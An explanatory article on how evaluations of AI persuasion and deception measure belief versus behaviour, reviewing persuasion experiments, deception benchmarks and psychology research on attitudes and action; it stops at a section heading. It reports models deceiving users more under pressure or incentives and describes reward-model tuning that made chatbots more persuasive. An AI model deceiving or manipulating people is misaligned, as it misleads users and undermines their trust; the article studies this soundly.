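# Belief change and behaviour change in evaluations of AI persuasion and deception

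## What do evaluations of AI persuasion and deception measure?

Evaluations of AI persuasion test whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people think or do. Evaluations of AI deception test whether a model misleads the people it works for or talks to. Universities, government institutes and the companies that build the models run both. The worries behind these evaluations are largely about behaviour, such as people voting differently, sending money to a fraudster or refusing a vaccine because of something a model told them. But most of the persuasion experiments measure opinions, and many of the deception tests collect no data on people. How much this matters depends on how closely behaviour follows opinion, which psychologists and political scientists were studying long before chatbots existed.

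### The basic terms

Suppose a chatbot talks to someone about a charity that hands out malaria nets. A *belief* is what the person takes to be true, such as that the charity saves lives cheaply. An *attitude* is how far they favour or oppose something, here the charity. An *intention* is what they say they will do, such as give next month. *Behaviour* is what somebody observes them doing, such as giving £1 at the end of the chat. Giving £500 is behaviour too, but it is also a *costly action*, one that uses up a person's money, time, effort, privacy or safety. The two gifts differ in degree, since £1 is also a cost, though one that few donors would notice. The distinction still matters because a chatbot that reliably gets people to give £1 may be unable to get them to give £500.

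*Persuasion* covers any communication meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats *manipulation* as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, and *deception* as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. A chatbot that shows a donor a good trial of malaria nets is persuading by rational means. If it invents the trial, or falsely hints that everyone else in the donor's street has already given, it is deceiving. If it plays on the donor's guilt to stop them thinking about where the money goes, it is manipulating them, even if everything it says is true.

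Some researchers define persuasion more narrowly. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, an experiment in which people debated an earlier OpenAI model, defines it as altering someone's "belief, position or opinion" and doesn't mention behaviour. An experiment that measures only opinion covers all of persuasion under this definition, but only part of it under the wider one.

### The standard experiment

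Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran one of the largest persuasion experiments to date, following the same steps as most others. The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant received one political issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to a conversation with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations could last from two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, all participants rated the same statements again.

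The result is a *treatment effect*, the average difference in an outcome between the people who received the treatment and those who received the control:

effect = average final rating (treated) − average final rating (control)

The first rating does not appear in this formula, but the analysis adjusts each person's final rating for it. People's political views differ far more than a nine-minute conversation will change them, and this variation makes a small effect hard to detect. The adjustment removes much of that variation.

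Experiments need a control group because the change between a person's first and last ratings can include drift unrelated to the argument. For example, people who first answer 100 can only stay there or go down, so their average rating will tend to fall slightly whatever they hear. With random assignment, this drift occurs in both groups and cancels out when they are compared. Some experiments also have the control group chat with the AI about a neutral topic, so that both groups have the experience of talking to a machine.

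Across three studies, with samples of 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Persuasive conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed 26.1 points. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate shift remained.

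The paper reports these figures in percentage points, but they are points on an agreement scale. An average shift of 9.4 could come from everyone moving nine or ten points, or from a tenth of participants moving almost the full length of the scale while the rest did not move, so it does not mean that 9.4% of participants changed their minds. These two patterns would have very different consequences for an election or a charity appeal. From here on, "points" means points on a rating scale, and "percentage points" (pp) means differences between shares of people.

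The researchers also used the outcome measure to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's rating. At each turn, the system drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. For the open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the effect. Instructing a model to argue with facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Both findings are about attitudes. Tuning a system this way makes it better at producing agreement on a scale, but the experiment could not show whether it also makes the system better at producing donations or votes.

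### An example from elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a similar design during three real election campaigns, with 2,306 participants in the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 in the 2025 Canadian federal election and 2,118 in the 2025 Polish presidential election. Participants placed themselves between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked with a model that argued for one of them. The experiments had no neutral chat, so the effect is the difference between participants whose model argued for one candidate and those whose model argued for the other. It was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

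A gap of this kind combines the effects of two advocates arguing in opposite directions, so the Canadian 10.0 is not directly comparable with the British study's 9.4. If both advocates in Canada were equally effective, each moved people by about five points. A smaller experiment with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, did include a control AI. Strong opponents who talked with the model arguing for legalisation ended 14.8 points more favourable than those who talked with the control.

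Even the small American figure is large for political campaigning. Bailey and Torres (2025) note in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the average effect of the traditional advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour than most, because they also asked people how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were held that day. In the United States, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump model rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Harris model, and Harris supporters showed nearly the same pattern in reverse. The researchers describe this as mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act. However,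 they measured stated intentions, and people who sincerely intend to vote may still not do so.

The Canadian results show that even answers on the same questionnaire may not change together. Preference between the candidates shifted by ten points, and people who had talked to a candidate's advocate were 8 to 10 pp more likely to say they would vote for that candidate than people who had talked to the opponent's. Yet neither candidate's supporters became significantly more likely to say they would vote at all. This is partly because the scale left little room for an increase, since the median Carney supporter had already put their likelihood of voting at 100 and the median Poilievre supporter at 99.

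In the American experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed only afterwards that it had instructions to persuade. People may well lower their guard for an adviser they think is impartial, which could limit how far the results apply to ordinary life. Another experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had the result described in its title, which is consistent with this. It also measured a different kind of outcome from the American experiment. ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and the researchers recorded whether they moved towards the answer that academic economists accept. This is a belief in the strict sense because it can be true or false, whereas support for a candidate or a policy is an attitude. Papers on AI persuasion often use "belief change" for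 both.

### Deception tests without anyone to deceive

Deception benchmarks differ more from these experiments than the similar vocabulary suggests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test situations with a rule for scoring whatever the model does in them. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, seven models each responded to 720 situations, and another LLM acted as judge and labelled the 5,040 responses. In some situations the user openly asks for help with deceiving somebody, and the judge decides whether the model's final answer assists. In others the judge reads the model's reasoning next to its answer, and has a separate label for responses that are wrong through error or incapacity. The score is a plain proportion:

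deception rate = deceptive responses ÷ all responses

*DecepEval* (2026) measures how much inducements raise a model's deception rate. It has 1,532 test cases in 28 professional scenarios, each with a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. These inducements raised deception across the nine models tested. *LH-Deception* (2025) follows models through long simulated interactions, and an AI auditor judges how often the model deceived and grades the severity from 0 to 4. Humans take part only as annotators, to check that the auditor's verdicts are reliable.

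If deception means causing a false belief, all of these scores count attempts to deceive, whether or not they succeed. A lie that would fool nobody adds as much to the deception rate as one that would fool an expert. Counting attempts is the right way to measure whether a model is honest, since a model that lies badly is still dishonest. But the score is much less informative about harm to the people being lied to, because it doesn't include what they came to believe or what they did as a result.

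Other benchmarks simulate the listener. OpenDeception, for example, has AI agents talk to one another. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation takes two parties and succeeds only if a person actually changes their view, so a test with simulated users can be no better than the simulation. Their own experiments with people, which recorded both beliefs and actions, give some support to this objection, because how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people.

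### How one meta-analysis pooled the outcomes

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, so its tables are a convenient place to see what a field has been measuring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers experiments that compared LLMs with human persuaders. Seven studies met its inclusion criteria and yielded 12 estimates from 17,422 participants.

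| What the study recorded | Estimates | Participants | How it was scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, policy support or attitude change | 8 | 15,083 | 5-point scale (six estimates) or 101-point scale (two) |
| How effective the message seemed | 2 | 1,245 | 5-point scale |
| Intention to act | 1 | 386 | 5-point scale |
| "Behaviour": compliance in a quiz | 1 | 708 | Proportion of answers |

Only one of the twelve estimates measures behaviour, and it covers 4% of the participants. Where a study offered a choice, the meta-analysts preferred intentions and compliance to ratings of how effective a message seemed, so the low share is not due to their passing over better measures. The one behavioural estimate is also a weak example of behaviour, because choosing an answer in a quiz, though an act, is very close to stating a belief. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which describes an automated system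 for producing meta-analyses, lists the same outcome as the average compliance rate across the quiz's persuasion questions, meaning how often people gave the answer the persuader was pushing.

To combine a five-point scale with a quiz score, Hölbling and colleagues converted everything to a *standardised effect*: the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals are spread around the average. (They used a version called Hedges' *g*, which adds a small correction for small samples.) The following made-up results all come out at 0.2:

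- a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1;
- a difference of 6 points on a 101-point scale with a standard deviation of 30;
- a rise in compliance from 45% to 55%, since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome near one half is about 0.5.

Pooling the three results requires converting them to one unit, and the arithmetic is sound. But the results are still measures of different things, so a reader who sees only the pooled figure cannot tell whether people found a message convincing, agreed with it or acted on it.

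The pooled figure was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so there was no evidence of an overall difference between LLMs and people. Because the comparison was with human persuaders, this result is compatible with both having a large effect or neither having one. The 12 estimates also varied far more than chance would produce, with about three quarters of the variation reflecting real differences between studies. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the style of conversation and the subject matter explained this variation. They did not test the type of outcome, and there was only one estimate for intention and one for behaviour, too few for a meaningful comparison.

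An earlier and broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang suggests that the type of outcome does matter. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that it covered 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people and analysed perceptions, attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately. AI did as well as human communicators on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but was less effective at changing intentions. Because these experiments measured more than beliefs, Akbulut and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that earlier studies of AI influence measured only belief change. They are close to right about political conversations with modern LLMs, which most of the recent work has studied. Newer work has started to measure behaviour as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested attitude change in one experiment and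 gifts of real money in another.

### Size and ranking

When the concern is about action, a study that records agreement is using it as a *surrogate measure*, an easily recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Medical trials do this when they report cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks. A surrogate can fail in two ways, which arguments about AI persuasion tend to conflate.

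Comparisons of effects on belief and behaviour can be misleading about size, because they need a common unit and the choice of unit affects the result. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a malaria charity by 10 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, and raises the share of people who donate from 10% to 13%. The standardised effects are 0.4 and 0.1, so the effect on behaviour is a quarter of the effect on attitude. But the charity also has 30% more donors than before, which it might not consider a small result.

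Ranking methods, models or messages by their effect on belief can also give a different order from ranking them by their effect on behaviour. Suppose three sets of instructions for the chatbot raise belief by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. If they raise giving by 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, belief change overstates the effect on giving twofold, but it still identifies the most effective instructions, and anyone who knows the ratio can correct for it. If they instead raise giving by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average effects on belief and giving are equal, but a test of belief would select the instructions that raise giving least.

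The ranking matters most when someone uses the test to make a choice, such as when a laboratory decides which model needs stronger safeguards, a regulator decides which techniques to restrict, or a campaign trains a reward model on earlier participants' ratings. Discounting the measured effects does not correct a wrong ranking. There is already reason to take this possibility seriously, since the petition experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour.

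## How well do attitudes and intentions predict what people do?

Social psychologists have argued since the 1930s about whether people's answers to questionnaires can substitute for observing what they do. The first reviewers of the evidence found almost no link between attitudes and behaviour. Later reviewers found a moderate one and worked out when it is stronger or weaker. But a link of any size does not show whether changing someone's attitude changes what they do, and researchers needed a different kind of study to answer that.

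### Early doubts

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was common. Of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited, only one refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said they would not.

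LaPiere's result is poor evidence that attitudes do not guide behaviour, though many accounts treat it as proof. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, and nearly half of the establishments never answered. LaPiere's letter asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had met two particular people travelling with a white American. Almost every establishment served the couple, so there was hardly any variation in behaviour for an attitude to predict. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that LaPiere was making a different point. He took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and was warning that a questionnaire may fail to measure it.

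Kruglanski and colleagues describe a later study by Linn that compared what the same people said and did. Linn asked white women whether they would hypothetically be interested in posing with a black man for a widely circulated photograph. Later the women received what looked like a real request to do so, as part of a racial integration programme. The two responses did not match for 59% of the women, and the mismatch was greatest among those who had first answered more positively. Those women also had the most room to fall short, since someone who refuses everything on a questionnaire can hardly agree to less in practice.

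In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that attitudes were more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them (quoted in Frymier and Nadler, 2017, *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*). This alarmed psychologists because it implied that campaigns to change attitudes might achieve nothing. A review from the late 1970s was only slightly more encouraging. Of its 54 studies, 25 found no significant relationship, and the correlations in the rest rarely exceeded 0.40 (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024, *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*).

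### How strong the link is

A correlation, written *r*, is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. Suppose half of a group favours the malaria charity and half of the group gives to it. If *r* is 0.3, then 65% of the people in favour give, and so do 35% of the others. If *r* is 0.5, the shares are 75% and 25%. So even a correlation of 0.3 can mean that supporters are nearly twice as likely to give as other people.

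The pessimism eased once researchers pooled many studies. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, combined 88 studies and found that attitudes predicted later behaviour substantially. They predicted it better when they were held with certainty, stayed stable, came to mind easily or rested on direct experience. In a recent overview, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (2025), Conner and Norman put the average correlation at 0.30 across 426 studies. But someone who has always given to charity will probably both like charities and give again, so part of this correlation reflects people continuing to do what they already did. When Conner and Norman controlled for past behaviour, which they could do in 239 studies, the correlation fell to 0.14. The lower figure is more relevant to persuasion because it measures how well attitudes predict changes in behaviour.

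How well attitudes predict behaviour also varies widely between situations. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) pooled 797 studies and estimated a correlation of 0.41 for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure. The correlation was weaker when people felt more pressure to act or found the act harder. If that pattern holds for giving, people's attitudes towards the malaria charity should predict who will give £500 less well than who will give £1.

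*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) found one of the highest average correlations between attitudes and behaviour, 0.52. It pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 people in total. Participants learned about something unfamiliar, rated it, and then had a chance to act. Because no one had prior experience with the object, the researchers could see which features of the first encounter made the attitude predictive.

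| Feature of the study | Correlation without it | Correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| People rated the act, rather than the object | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| People received one-sided information | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Rating and act were equally public or private | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| People attended to feelings before an act done for pleasure, or to reasons before a practical one | 0.23 | 0.56 |

(The last two rows compare a poor match with a close one and leave out the cases in between.)

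Stability accounted for much of this. An attitude can guide later behaviour only if it lasts, and attitudes lasted longer when people formed them from relevant, one-sided information. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, less than half of the attitude shift that GPT-4o produced remained after a month, even though persuasive chatbots supply one-sided information, which should help attitudes last.

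The 0.52 is probably close to the upper limit. Only one of the studies took place in the field. Most of the others were done in laboratories with students, and in 44% of the conditions researchers measured the behaviour immediately after the attitude. About half concerned things that mattered little to the participants, such as which puzzle to play with. Voters and charity donors, unlike people who have never seen a puzzle before, have habits, loyalties and earlier opinions that could compete with a new attitude.

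### Matching the question to the act

One explanation for the early failures is that researchers asked about one thing and observed another. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) described every act as having four elements: an action, a target, a context and a time. Someone might give £20 (action) to a malaria charity (target) through its website (context) this month (time). They reviewed the existing research and found that attitudes and behaviour were strongly related only when they shared at least the same action and target. Psychologists call this the *compatibility principle*. A question about foreign aid in general shares none of the four elements with the £20 gift, so it should predict the gift poorly even if people answer it sincerely. LaPiere asked in his letter about the right action, accepting guests, but the target was a whole ethnic group.

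Most political persuasion experiments with AI would do badly by this standard. People who rate their agreement with a statement about housing policy are evaluating the policy rather than anything they might do. A weak link between that rating and signing a particular petition would be unsurprising, even if the conversation had changed their minds. Lin and colleagues came much closer to naming an act when they asked about voting intentions.

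Compatibility has drawbacks, though. The more exactly a question describes the act, the closer it comes to asking people to forecast their own behaviour, so it may predict that behaviour well without explaining much about it. The experimenter also has to know in advance which act matters. For a general worry, such as a population slowly losing trust in vaccines, there may be no single act to name.

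General attitudes do better when researchers add up many acts. Any one donation depends on accidents, such as whether the donor had just paid the rent, and these tend to cancel out over a year of giving. If an attitude has a correlation of *r* with each of *k* acts, and the acts have a correlation of *c* with one another, its correlation with their total is

*r* × √*k* ÷ √(1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

With *r* and *c* both at 0.2, the attitude's correlation with the total of ten acts is 0.38, nearly double its correlation with any one of them. Part of Wicker's pessimism may therefore reflect how hard single acts are to predict. The higher correlation for totals helps little when a single act causes the harm, such as transferring savings to a fraudster.

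In a randomised experiment, the noise in single acts does not bias the estimated treatment effect, but it widens the spread of outcomes and so shrinks the standardised effect. An effect on behaviour can therefore look weaker than an effect on attitude partly because behaviour is noisier.

Self-reports distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Many studies ask people what they did instead of observing it, and Kraus found higher correlations in those studies. This may be because people who have just praised exercise want to appear consistent, or because people who exaggerate on one question also exaggerate on the next. Stated intentions may also be unreliable when participants work out that a study is trying to persuade them, as Ji (2026) warns in *When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior*. Participants could easily work this out during a nine-minute conversation with an insistent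 chatbot.

*Attitudes and behavior*, an older review of this literature, concluded that attitudes correlate with behaviour strongly enough to suggest some causal link, but not strongly enough to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures". That conclusion has held up well.

### From beliefs to intentions to action

The best-known account of how an attitude leads to an act is the *theory of planned behaviour*, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed from earlier work with Martin Fishbein. In this theory the immediate cause of an act is the intention to perform it, and three things shape the intention:

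- the person's attitude towards the act;
- the *subjective norm*, meaning whether they think people who matter to them would approve;
- *perceived behavioural control*, meaning how far they think they are able to do it.

Control also matters after the intention has formed, since people who intend to do something beyond their means will fail.

Each of the three rests on beliefs. For the attitude, the theory multiplies how likely the person thinks each outcome is by how good or bad they think it would be, and adds up the results:

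attitude = sum of (likelihood of outcome × value of outcome)

Suppose a potential donor thinks a gift has a 0.5 chance of helping a child, which they value at +3, and a 0.8 chance of leaving them short of money, which they value at −2. The total is 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, so they are slightly against giving. A chatbot then presents good evidence about malaria nets, which raises their first estimate to 0.9 and the total to 2.7 − 1.6 = 1.1. They now favour giving, but whether they intend to give still depends on what their family would think and whether they believe they can afford it, so a real change in belief may not change what they do.

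Conner and Norman report average correlations of 0.51 between attitudes and intentions, 0.42 between intentions and behaviour, and 0.30 between attitudes and behaviour. When they held intentions constant, the correlation between attitudes and behaviour fell to 0.12, so intentions seem to account for most of that link. Intentions, like attitudes, predict behaviour much better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and at 0.27 among people whose intentions fluctuated.

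### Why a good predictor may be a poor target

All of this evidence compares people who already differ in their attitudes or intentions, whereas a chatbot or a campaign tries to change those of a single person. In the 1963 address *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, the psychologist Leon Festinger complained that hardly anyone had tested whether people behave differently after their attitudes change. He was willing to grant that existing attitudes are related to behaviour, but he could not find evidence that changing them changes behaviour, and the results of the few available studies ran somewhat against expectations.

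The two questions can have different answers. Suppose 1,000 people hear about the malaria charity, and half of them grew up in families that gave to charity. That upbringing makes people think well of charities and, separately, gives them the habit of donating. Within each half, people who favour the charity are no more likely to give than people who do not.

| | In favour | Not in favour |
|---|---|---|
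| Grew up with giving | 450, of whom 360 give | 50, of whom 40 give |
| Did not | 50, of whom 10 give | 450, of whom 90 give |
| Everyone | 500, of whom 370 give (74%) | 500, of whom 130 give (26%) |

The correlation between attitude and giving is 0.48, higher than most that psychologists find. Winning over 200 of the people not in favour would still produce no more donors, because the giving is caused by the habit, which the chatbot did not change. An analyst who took the correlation as a measure of influence would wrongly predict 96 more donors, because the shares in the bottom row differ by 48 percentage points.

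Behaviour can also cause attitudes. Albarracín and colleagues suggest that people may report attitudes that justify what they already do. They cite research on financial literacy, which correlates at 0.29 with sensible financial behaviour overall but at only 0.09 when researchers measured literacy first and behaviour later. Having a pension may have led some people to learn about pensions.

Persuasion can also change behaviour where attitudes don't predict it. If everyone in a town feels equally lukewarm about the charity, their attitudes cannot predict who gives, but a message that made everyone more enthusiastic might still raise a lot of money. The correlation between attitudes and behaviour therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on what persuasion can achieve, and the only way to find out is to change people's attitudes and observe what they do.

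### Experiments that changed intentions and attitudes

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group, the treatment significantly changed intentions, and the researchers then measured behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. For an act that about half of people would perform anyway, that increase in behaviour is equivalent to about 18 percentage points.

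So changing intentions does change behaviour, but by roughly half as much in standardised units, which is less than the correlations had led people to expect. McDermott and colleagues (2016) cite an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, so intentions account for 28% of the variance in behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, conclude more generally that we cannot infer how much changing something will change behaviour from how well it predicts behaviour.

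Other researchers have repeated this kind of analysis. Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, in *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy*, pooled 193 experimental tests in health, including 87 in which the treatment had changed attitudes. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) looked only at physical activity, and McDermott and colleagues looked at physical activity and healthy eating.

| Meta-analysis | Experiments or treatments | What the treatments changed | Size of that change (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
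|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | Intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | Intentions | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | Intentions | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | 87 | Attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Behaviour moved in every row, by between a third and four fifths as much as the attitude or intention. It would be a mistake to use any of these ratios to estimate behaviour change from attitude or intention change in AI experiments. All four meta-analyses included only treatments that had significantly changed the attitude or intention, which favours experiments where chance exaggerated that change. Changes in behaviour were not selected in a similar way, so some of the drop between the two columns is a statistical artefact, and the noise in single acts accounts for some more.

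These ratios may also be too high. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07) but behaviour still rose by 0.20. Treatments evidently also affected behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people skills or giving them confidence. If the two sets of experiments are otherwise alike, which is uncertain, an extra 0.59 in intention brought an extra 0.16 in behaviour, about a quarter as much. A chatbot that only argues may produce a ratio closer to this one than to the one in Webb and Sheeran's headline figures.

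Webb and Sheeran also examined when changed intentions had more effect:

- Intentions mattered more when people had real control over the act, as the theory of planned behaviour would suggest.
- They mattered less for acts that people repeat often in the same setting, where habit takes over.
- Effects were larger when researchers followed people for up to eleven and a half weeks than when they followed them for longer.
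- Effects were larger for healthy acts, such as exercise, than for risky ones, which often depend on who else is present.

Effects also tended to be larger when researchers measured behaviour objectively than when they relied on self-reports. This is compatible with Kraus's finding, because people who exaggerate on every question strengthen a correlation across people, whereas random assignment in an experiment balances this exaggeration across groups. Self-reports then inflate the effect only if the treatment itself makes people exaggerate more, which is a risk when participants know what the persuader wanted.

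People sometimes fail to act on their intentions because they forget or never find the right moment. Psychologists therefore use *implementation intentions*, which are plans of the form "if it is Monday evening, I will go to the gym".

### Which causes of behaviour are worth targeting

If attitudes and intentions are only two of the things that govern behaviour, a persuader might do better to target others. Albarracín and colleagues compared supposed causes of behaviour by reviewing meta-analyses from health, the environment and other fields. For each one, they reported how strongly it is related to behaviour across people and how much behaviour changes when a programme is run to alter it.

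They used odds ratios. The odds of an act are the number of people who do it divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in one group as in the other. (If 30% of people act without the programme, an odds ratio of 2 means 46% act with it, not 60%.) The last column below converts the average effects in this way.

| Target | Odds ratio across people | Odds ratio from programmes | Share acting, if 30% would otherwise |
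|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2.15 | 1.11 | 32% |
| General attitudes | 2.58 | 1.35 | 37% |
| Beliefs | 1.89 | 1.43 | 38% |
| Attitudes towards the act | 3.70 | 2.09 | 47% |
| Habits | 6.17 | 2.65 | 53% |

In every row, the relationship across people is stronger than the effect of the programmes. Giving people facts has almost no effect on behaviour on average, and changing their view of a topic has little more. Programmes aimed at attitudes towards the act itself do much better, with an odds ratio of 2.09, equivalent to a standardised effect of about 0.4, which is close to what Sheeran and colleagues found. The compatibility principle thus seems to apply to changing behaviour as well as to predicting it. Programmes that made the behaviour easier to carry out by improving access, for instance by adding places to get vaccinated, did better than those aimed at any of the individual targets,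 with an average odds ratio of 4.89.

The examples behind these averages suggest that changing people's beliefs may do little to change their behaviour. Experiments that taught students to believe their abilities can grow changed academic performance by only 0.04 standard deviations, even when the students adopted the belief. In an unpublished meta-analysis, neither providing information nor correcting misinformation raised vaccination (odds ratios of 1.04 and 0.94). False information could still do harm, because giving someone a reason to stay at home may be easier than getting them to book an appointment and travel to it.

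The ranking has weaknesses that matter here. Albarracín and colleagues sorted programmes by what the designers meant to change, and could not verify what each one changed. A programme aimed at beliefs may have failed because changing beliefs does not change behaviour, or because it did not change beliefs in the first place. Modern chatbots do seem to change beliefs, so results from leaflets and lessons may understate their effect on behaviour. Programmes aimed at attitudes towards an act usually worked on norms and perceived control as well, so we cannot attribute their whole effect to attitudes. The categories also cover different behaviours, and part of the gap between them may arise because some behaviours are easier to change than others.

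### Choosing between two messages

Even if effects on behaviour are weak, attitudes may still show which of two messages works better. This would help campaign designers, because testing messages on a questionnaire is far cheaper than tracking what thousands of people do. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe (2021) examined 317 studies covering 22 message variations, each a choice between two ways of presenting a case. The advantage of one version over the other was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide, and O'Keefe recommends them for testing messages in advance.

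This is the best evidence in favour of the standard persuasion experiment, and Webb and Sheeran's results are consistent with it. Across their experiments, the change in intentions and the change in behaviour had a correlation of 0.57. If both changes follow a bell curve, the experiment with the larger change in intentions will also have the larger change in behaviour in about 69% of random pairs. The change in intentions is therefore a useful predictor, though it would be wrong for almost a third of pairs.

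O'Keefe's finding offers limited reassurance, because the messages in such studies rarely differ much. In the review *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021), O'Keefe and Hoeken found that the typical choice between designs made a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, and that the design with the better average could easily do worse in a new study. When two versions are nearly equal on every measure, the measures will agree, but this is weak evidence that they would agree about versions that differ more. AI developers compare treatments that differ far more, such as a model that recites evidence and one that presses for a commitment.

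The petition experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* are a harder test, and the conditions that most increased support for a petition were not reliably the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The choice of measure may also have lowered the correlations. The comparison used people's support for the petition, not their intention to sign it, and O'Keefe found intention to be the most reliable measure.

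## Why can belief change without action, and action without belief?

Rational, sincere people can change their minds and do nothing, or do something new without changing their minds. A simple model of a single decision shows how both happen. It also helps to sort researchers' explanations, because most concern a particular part of the decision.

### A model of one decision

Suppose a passenger's train was late and they may have a right to a £10 refund, but would have to fill in a long form to claim it. Their *belief* is how likely they think the claim is to succeed. The *value at stake* is the £10, and the *cost* is whatever the time and trouble are worth to them. They will claim if

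belief × value at stake > cost

and if something prompts them to think about it, such as an email from the train company.

Suppose this passenger would fill in the form only for an expected gain of more than £8. A chatbot raises their estimate of the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. That is a large change in belief, but the expected gain rises only from £4 to £6, so they still don't claim. If the form were shorter and they needed only £5 to make it worthwhile, the same conversation would lead them to claim.

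A second passenger is already 90% sure of success but finds the form so tedious that filling it in would be as bad as losing £9.50. When the company simplifies the form, that burden falls to the equivalent of £8.50, and the passenger claims even though their belief hasn't changed.

| | Belief | Belief × £10 | Cost | Do they claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passenger, long form | 0.4, then 0.6 | £4, then £6 | £8 | No, and still no |
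| First passenger, short form | 0.4, then 0.6 | £4, then £6 | £5 | No, then yes |
| Second passenger | 0.9 throughout | £9 throughout | £9.50, then £8.50 | No, then yes |

The model is a way to keep track of the conditions that must be met before someone acts. It is not a theory of how people think, and few of them do this sum in their heads.

The effect of a change in belief on a group's behaviour depends on how many of its members were close to acting. If 1,000 passengers all raise their belief from 0.4 to 0.6, and their costs of claiming are spread evenly between £0 and £10, the number who claim rises from 400 to 600. If all their costs lie between £7 and £10, nobody claims before or after. If all their costs lie between £4 and £6, nobody claims before and everybody does after. A researcher who recorded only beliefs would see the same result in all three groups.

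In this model, ranking messages by how much they change belief can also give the wrong ranking for action. Suppose the form costs everyone £8. One message raises sceptics' belief from 0.1 to 0.5, and another raises the belief of people who were nearly convinced from 0.75 to 0.85. The first message changes belief four times as much but produces no claims, while the second gets everyone who hears it to claim. So effects on belief and action can be unrelated across messages even when each person's action depends on their belief.

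### Why a changed belief may lead to no action

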